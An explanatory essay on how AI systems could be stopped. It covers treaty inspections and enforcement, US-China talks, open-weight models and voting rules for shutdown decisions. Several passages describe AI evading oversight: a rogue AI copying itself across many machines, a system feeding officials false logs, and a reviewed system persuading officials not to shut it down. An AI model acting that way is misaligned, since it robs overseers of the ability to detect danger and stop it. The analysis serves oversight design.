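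Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips are doing. They could watch the site, measure its electricity use and rerun some of the work to see whether the operator described it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between the chips. A cluster with slow cables can run a finished model but can't train a large one, because training needs much faster connections.

If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The treaty therefore includes a power to shut down AI systems even when no incident has occurred. For example, a hospital could lose its AI because inspection methods had fallen behind.

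### A suspected secret training run

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

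Suppose an engineer tells the Canadian government that Brazil has 1,000 undeclared H100s and is training a large model on them. The treaty sets out these steps:

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | If the chips were in China instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada asks for an explanation | Canada | Brazil must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days | The same |
| Inspectors enter the site | The United States and China, by consensus | Brazil must let them in within 24 hours of the decision | China could block the inspection |
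| The Council finds a violation, and can call for sanctions or make Brazil give up chips | The United States and China, by consensus | None | China could block the finding |
| A member sabotages, seizes or destroys the chips | Any member with "credible evidence" | None | Any member could still do this |

This is probably fast enough. Extrapolating from the paper's figures for 16 H100s, 1,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous. The same chips would need almost four months to do ten times as much training, so a week's delay would rarely be decisive unless Brazil had much better training methods than anyone else.

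The last column shows a more serious problem, which is that the two countries most able to build superintelligence could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The treaty's only remaining remedy would then be the violent one. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, with full access to the technical body's information. That might give Washington better evidence about a Chinese site, but inspectors still could not enter if China vetoed the inspection.

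The member that acts would also judge its own evidence. The Council would review the action afterwards, but if the United States had acted, it could presumably veto a finding against itself.

### Would the United States and China sign?

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They argue that it would if leaders understood the danger, because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them, and superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. In terms of the earlier payoff tables, the two countries would then be in an assurance game, and inspections would give each the confidence to stop. Abecassis, one of the paper's authors, compares the treaty to military alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

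The comparison works only if both governments see the threat as urgent and shared, and their talks in 2026 suggest that they don't yet. At a three-day summit in Washington in September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) describes China's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

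Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The incident channel could be useful even if nothing else comes of the talks. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a prompt call from Washington could correct them. But US officials would first have to know whose agents they were, and finding that out took a week in July. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government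 had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump rejected stricter rules on November 19, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but news organizations disagree about his words. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". In the first version he rejects strict rules of any kind, and in the second he rejects international rules in particular. Either position would rule out MIRI's treaty. Trump did say that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

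Xi was more open to cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. That is much less than agreeing to let American inspectors into Chinese data centers, and calling for restraint is easier for the country that is behind. Days before the meeting, the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

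Trump and Xi did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Scher and colleagues imagine a treaty growing out of steps like this one. Their first stage includes a joint declaration by the two heads of state, and the second includes secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs. The two governments have parts of both stages in place, but nothing they have announced limits what anyone may train.

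### Cheaper training

Suppose the two countries signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, training a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week, without telling anybody. Ho and colleagues later estimated a rate of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which would cut the four years to two and a half.

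The research restrictions are meant to prevent this. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so American and Chinese officials could interview many of them and track where they work. The technical body could also lower the limits as methods improved. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing. Scher had already acknowledged how hard it would be to verify compliance in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025).

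The plan has also become harder to enforce in the year since it came out. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Inspectors would now have to check whether legally running models were doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues call this much harder than detecting training, and they warned that a delay would make monitoring more difficult.

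### Abuse of power

The treaty would give the United States and China great power over everyone else's computers. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from an American and a Chinese official. The two governments could also amend the treaty without a vote by the other members. A country that disliked the changes could leave after a year's notice, but only if it gave up its large chip clusters or made them permanently useless.

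Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers. But they argue that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doesn't will see the treaty as a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against an uncertain danger.

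The consensus rule keeps the United States and China from using the Council against each other. It doesn't protect Brazil when the two agree, for instance because both want fewer competitors. The draft allows the Council to add members, but the existing members would choose them.

### The risk of war

Military strikes are the treaty's last resort, after trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, a member could skip the earlier steps. It could act against both members and non-members, and would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members would promise not to treat a justified action as aggression.

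Scher and colleagues argue that stating all this openly makes a strike less likely, because every government knows what would provoke one. But a country that never signed the treaty has not promised not to retaliate. If it has nuclear weapons, other governments may not dare to enforce the treaty, and a mistaken strike could kill far more people than most AI incidents. The paper cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, but the three countries were at war eight months later.

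The paper mentions a less violent option that the draft omits. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that if one country withdrew, the other could permanently disable its clusters. This would avoid a bombing, but each government would have to trust the other not to use the switch in a quarrel over trade or Taiwan.

### Models that nobody can recall

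Even a treaty that every country obeyed would not stop people from running open-weight models they had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that preventing this is not feasible, and propose only to limit how much further people could train such models.

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, so someone could run a very large model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Under the limits, they could also legally retrain it for about a week, which is much longer than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

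Several parties can still make a dangerous open-weight model harder to get or use:

- *Hosting sites* such as Hugging Face can take the weights down. This stops casual users, but anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere.
- *Cloud providers* can refuse to run the model and close the accounts of customers who do. They need some way to tell what a customer is running, and they can't stop people who own their machines.
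- *Governments* can order both of these, ban the model, seize computers and restrict the sale of chips. Their orders mostly stop at the border, so the British government's reason for refusing a kill switch applies with full force here.
- *The developer* can test the model before release and keep the weights private if it is dangerous. Afterwards it can only decline to publish the next version.

Once the developer releases the weights, therefore, no single party can stop the model for everyone. Governments could set rules for such releases, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for open-weight models that might help someone make biological weapons.

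Open-weight models also benefit people who distrust whoever can shut an AI system down, because they can keep running their own copies. A British hospital running one on its own computers would have lost nothing when the US government took Fable offline, and Hugging Face relied on one to analyze the July attack.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

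If the gap Epoch AI reports between open and closed models holds, an open-weight model will match Fable 5's June 2026 hacking skills around the start of 2027. Shutting down a closed model because of what it can do therefore delays wider access to those abilities by only months. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws the model can find, as Anthropic's partners were doing when the June order cut off their access to Mythos 5.

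### Worldwide responses

A rogue AI might copy itself to so many machines that nobody could stop the copies one by one. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines three responses: setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics; shutting down the global internet; and using a specialized AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found that none of these is reliable and all could cause catastrophic collateral damage.

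Vermeer chose options that one country could in principle carry out alone and quickly, but each would probably need other countries to cooperate or at least hold back. Other nuclear powers would have to believe beforehand that a nuclear explosion was not the start of a war. An internet shutdown would need network operators on every continent to disconnect at about the same time, because data can take another route through networks that are still connected. An AI sent to hunt another one would have to enter computers all over the world, and their owners and governments might well regard it as a second attack.

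## How many people must agree: decision rules compared

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, one secretary could order a shutdown alone. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree before inspectors could enter a suspicious data center. Requiring more people to agree reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that real dangers are missed. The size of both effects depends on how often the people are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong at the same time.

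### Five officials

Suppose five officials each review a running AI system and say whether to stop it. If the system is safe enough, each official has a 5 percent chance of wrongly calling for a stop. If it is dangerous, each has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so one official's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If any one of them may stop the system, a safe system keeps running only when all five judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.95^5, or 77.4 percent, so the chance of a false alarm is 22.6 percent. The group misses a danger only if all five members miss it, and the chance of that is 0.2^5, or 0.03 percent.

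If all five officials must agree, a false alarm happens only when all five are wrong, a chance of 0.05^5, or about one in three million. But any one official can cause a miss, so the chance of a miss is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2 percent.

If three must agree, the group errs when three or more of the five officials err. There are ten ways to pick three officials out of five, five ways to pick four, and one way to pick them all. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5, or 0.12 percent. The same sum with 0.2 in place of 0.05 and 0.8 in place of 0.95 gives a 5.8 percent chance of a miss.

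To choose among these rules, we also need to know how often the danger is real and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1 percent of the systems are dangerous, the officials will see 100 dangerous systems and 9,900 safe ones in 10,000 reviews. The table assigns each false alarm a penalty of 1 and adds a rule that requires two officials.

| How many must agree | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total cost if a miss is 100 times as bad | Total cost if a miss is 1,000 times as bad |
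|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2,240 | 0.03 | 2,243 | 2,272 |
| Two | 224 | 0.7 | 291 | 896 |
| Three | 11 | 5.8 | 591 | 5,803 |
| All five | Almost none | 67.2 | 6,723 | 67,232 |

Among the three original rules, the majority rule does the least expected harm if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the any-one rule does the least if a miss is 1,000 times as bad. The two do equal harm at about 390 times. The two-official rule does less harm than either in both columns, because a second opinion removes nine out of ten false alarms and the group still misses fewer than one danger in a hundred.

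One official deciding alone would raise 495 false alarms and miss 20 dangers, which is worse than the two-official rule on both counts.

These costs leave out how people would react to false alarms under the any-one rule. Only about 4 percent of its shutdowns would involve a real danger. Hospitals and companies that had been through the false alarms might well ignore the next order, or lobby to abolish the officials' power.

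### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general form of this problem. When every member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, because the member who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

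In their model, an action has a true value V that nobody knows. Each of N people, none of them selfish or biased, estimates it as V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the action is harmful, each person has a probability of 1 − F(−V) of thinking it beneficial, and the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − F(−V)^N. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person does is about 50 percent with four people and 58 percent with five.

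The harmful action could be shutting down a safe system or releasing a dangerous one. Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy for either mistake.

The members can share what they know, although this takes time, may spread dangerous information and doesn't always produce agreement.

Officials can also allow for the unilateralist's curse in their own judgment. If one official sees signs of danger, the chance that the danger is real is 14 percent on that evidence alone. But under the any-one rule, this official's vote changes the outcome only if the other four have seen nothing, and in that case the chance falls to 0.03 percent. The official should therefore not vote to unplug unless a miss is more than 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

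The members can instead defer to a law, a designated person or a majority vote, while keeping their own opinions. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." Even letting the tallest member decide would lift the curse, but the group would then have to accept that person's errors. American microbiologists did better in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

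A voting rule has to specify who votes. Counting only those who can carry out the action makes the voters easy to identify, but it can skew the result, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. In a vote among frontier developers on whether to keep building more powerful AI, anyone who had declined to start such a company because of the danger would have no say. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the action would affect, which for a widely used model would mean hundreds of millions of people. They leave open who should vote.

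One objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest, and that people without access might have voted for the leak. An online response, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop others from acting.

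Applied to shutdowns, the 0.03 percent figure assumes that four equally capable colleagues looked at the system and saw nothing wrong. If they never looked, or saw different evidence, their silence is very weak evidence against a lone engineer's alarm. The engineer should therefore be able to get a second person to examine the evidence quickly, which is also how the two-official rule would work in practice.

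### When one party can keep going

A single party can often stop one AI system, so it makes sense to worry that someone will do so too readily. But stopping a whole technology requires every developer to stop, so any one of them can prevent it by continuing.

Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse, except that one party can block an action instead of taking it. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the underworld will release the god Baldr only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can also block a resolution that all the others support.

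Suppose a halt to AI development really would be beneficial, with a V of 1, and each developer judges it with the same random errors as before. The chance that at least one developer thinks the halt is a mistake and carries on is again 58 percent with five developers, and rises to 97 percent with twenty. These developers care only about the common good, so the figures don't include the effect of competitive pressure, which makes real developers want to race.

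A majority vote helps here only if the losers obey it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, and the fifth wants to take part but will go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that excluding the fifth country from the vote may be fair and could encourage others to accept such votes. But exclusion wouldn't stop it from acting, so the others would still have to make it comply, persuade it, or deny it the necessary equipment, as MIRI's treaty would do with chips.

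People can therefore want different rules for the two problems without contradicting themselves. They might let any of several companies cut off an agent in a hospital's network, but want a binding law to halt AI development, because one refusal is enough to make the halt fail.

### Two findings for a shutdown and a vote against it

Even a group that has settled on majority voting can contradict itself. Suppose three officials may order a shutdown only if a system is out of control and the likely harm is grave. They vote as follows:

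| | Is it out of control? | Is the harm grave? | Shut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Official B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Official C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official has reasoned correctly, yet the group has found that the system meets both conditions for a shutdown and has voted against shutting it down.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with three conditions, in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a safety device. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device would work, and a majority thinks they can afford it, but all three vote against buying it because each rejects a different condition. The British amendment also has three conditions, so a committee applying it could end up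 in the same position, but giving the power to one minister avoids this.

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They ask for a procedure that works for any combination of rational opinions, gives every member the same weight, and treats every question in the same way. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. A group has to give something up, and they discuss several ways of doing so:

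- *Vote only on the conditions.* The officials in the table would then have to shut the system down, although two of them oppose it.
- *Give one person the last word.* This is consistent, but the group loses the protection of having several judges.
- *Require a large majority for every finding.* With two conditions and a conclusion, more than two-thirds would have to support each one, which means all three officials. The group can't contradict itself, but it may fail to decide anything.
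- *Discuss the case until opinions converge.* This may work, but not necessarily in the time available.

Requiring a large majority is riskier for a shutdown than for most decisions, because a dangerous AI system would keep running while the officials were deadlocked. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs so much agreement would be "in a state of suspended animation".

Voting on the conditions seems best when a law sets them, because the officials can publish findings that support their order and a court can check each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* adds that the better procedure depends on what the voters are good at judging. Engineers may know whether a system is out of control, while hospital managers may know how much harm it could do to patients. Perhaps neither group is particularly good at the combined question. But voting on the conditions also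 lets an official who opposes a shutdown vote dishonestly on one of them to prevent it.

### What "we decided" can mean

In the table, the officials can truthfully say "we decided that the system is out of control and the harm is grave" if they count votes on the conditions, and "we decided not to shut it down" if they count votes on the conclusion. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* cites the political scientist William Riker's argument that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting procedure that produces it.

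List distinguishes three things that people mean when they attribute an opinion to a group:

- An *aggregate* attitude summarizes individual opinions, as a poll does. The people in it need not know each other or be able to act together.
- A *common* attitude is one that every member holds, and that every member knows the others hold.
- A *corporate* attitude belongs to an organization that can form goals and act on them, such as a court or a company.

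The meaning of "we" in "we can unplug it" often shifts. A poll may show that most Americans want to pause AI development, but the respondents are not an organization that can pause anything. OpenAI is such an organization, but it can fail to act on what some of its members know, as it did with the agents' message board.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, finds further ambiguities in the claim that a group believes something: who counts as a member, what share of the members must agree, and whether to count their conclusions or their reasons. In his example, 100 people at a factory watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests, and each person thinks the batch failed a different test. Nobody believes the batch is safe, yet for each test, 99 of them believe the batch passed. Pettigrew thinks that it is correct to say the group believes the batch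 is safe, but that people should stop making such statements because listeners so easily misunderstand them.

There is good reason to be suspicious if a developer announces that "we" found a model safe. The developer would be more informative if it said who examined the model, what each person concluded and how many had to agree.

Common attitudes matter most when people will act only together. List uses a well-known puzzle about two generals on separate hills who can win only if they attack at the same time, but who must communicate through a messenger who may get lost. The first general sends a plan but can't know that it arrived. The second confirms it but can't know that the confirmation arrived, and no number of further messages can make both generals certain that the other will attack. Two developers who would each stop if the other did could have a similar difficulty if they relied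 on private assurances.

A public commitment works better because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. List describes research on the end of footbinding in China, where parents formed associations and publicly promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Developers could likewise announce a halt together, though others couldn't tell from a public promise whether a developer was secretly training a model.

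### Officials who make the same mistake

The five officials' low error rates depend heavily on their errors being independent. People who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

Suppose that in one out of ten dangerous cases, the system sends all five officials the same false logs and they all believe them. Each official misses about 11 percent of the remaining cases, and so still misses 20 percent overall. But under the any-one rule, the group's misses rise from 0.03 percent to 10 percent. The majority rule now does less total harm than the any-one rule even if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, because the any-one rule still raises 2,240 false alarms and now catches only slightly more dangers.

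Adding officials wouldn't help, since a hundred people reading the same false logs would all be wrong. It would be more useful to give the five officials different evidence, for instance by showing one the developer's records and another the victims' records. False alarms can have a common source too. If several companies call the White House about the same jailbreak, their calls may amount to only one piece of evidence.

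Shared interests, like shared evidence, can lead people to make the same mistakes. Five officials who owe their jobs to the same president, or five engineers who own shares in the developer, are likely to miss the same dangers.

Discussion makes the officials less independent, but often better informed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is usually beneficial, but groups can also spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. To keep some independence and still learn from each other, officials can each write down a judgment before the discussion and vote after it. Even if everyone changes sides, there is a record of what they first thought.

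### An AI system that argues its case

The officials might also consult an AI system about the danger, possibly the one they are thinking of stopping. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

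The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics and prepare in advance. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about an unrelated subject, and AI moved it by a further 4.6 points. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

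In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, more than three times as much as professional canvassers from a fundraising company did.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54, and arrived almost instantly. An AI limited to human speed and reply length did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

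None of these people was deciding whether to shut anything down, and an official with a duty to investigate might be harder to persuade than a survey participant. AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions. This decline is reassuring about elections but much less so about emergencies, where a system might need to delay a decision by only an hour.

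Persuasion affects some decision rules more than others. Suppose a dangerous system persuades half of the officials who notice the danger into believing that nothing is wrong. The table compares this case with independent errors and with the false logs.

| How many must agree | Missed dangers with independent errors | With false logs in one case out of ten | If the system persuades half of the alarmed officials |
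|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.03% | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Two | 0.7% | 10.1% | 33.7% |
| Three | 5.8% | 11.0% | 68.3% |
| All five | 67.2% | 50.1% | 99.0% |

If all five officials must agree to a shutdown, the system can prevent it by persuading just one of them, whereas if any one official can order it, the system has to persuade everyone who is worried. The any-one rule is the most vulnerable, however, to an AI trying to get a safe system shut down, such as one working for a competitor, because that AI would have to persuade only one official.

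The officials can reduce both risks by not discussing the decision with the system under review. If they need answers from it, the experiments suggest limiting how much it can write and how fast, and having someone check its claims before the officials read them.

### Different rules for stopping and restarting

A group can use different rules for stopping a system and restarting it. For example, one official could be allowed to stop it, while several would have to agree to a restart. Rules in other fields also make some actions easier than others, though for different reasons.

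The US president can order a nuclear launch alone, but two officers must act together to fire a land-based missile. Requiring two officers makes an accidental or unauthorized launch less likely, but it protects much less against a mistaken order from the president. In AI, the closest counterpart to a launch is probably releasing a model's weights, because nobody can take them back. A shutdown is usually easier to reverse, so there is less reason to require several people to agree to it.

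Except late in the day, US stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they close until the next day. Officials set these thresholds in advance, so nobody has to agree to stop trading during a crash or to resume it after the shorter halts. Resuming automatically works because the halt gives frightened investors time to think. A 15-minute pause would not make a dangerous AI system safer, so restarting it automatically would be a mistake unless somebody had examined it first.

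Aircraft grounding is a better model. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the plane the next day, without waiting for the United States, which did so two days later. Each regulator also decided for itself when the plane could return. American regulators approved it in November 2020 and European ones in January 2021, after changes to its software and pilot training. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. An airline could fly the plane between two countries only if both allowed it, so either country could stop the flights.

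The five officials could use a similar rule, under which any one of them may stop a system but four must agree that it is safe before it can restart. If they review each stopped system with fresh evidence and make independent errors, only about 51 of the 2,240 false alarms would remain after the review. They would still miss, or wrongly restart, fewer than one of the 100 dangerous systems. The rule would also cause more than 2,000 short interruptions, so the review has to be fast. It would suit an internal test much better than a model that hospitals rely on.

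Requiring agreement for a restart also lets members obstruct it. If all five had to approve, a safe system would stay off 22.6 percent of the time even if everyone were honest, and a single member with a grudge against the developer could keep it off indefinitely.

The rules must therefore also settle what happens if the officials can't agree. The system could stay off until enough officials approve a restart, or come back on after a week unless enough vote to extend the shutdown. Keeping it off is safer if the system may be out of control, but a time limit makes the power harder to abuse. One official alone decided when Fable could return in June, whereas OpenAI's board in 2023 could not stop others from reversing its decision.
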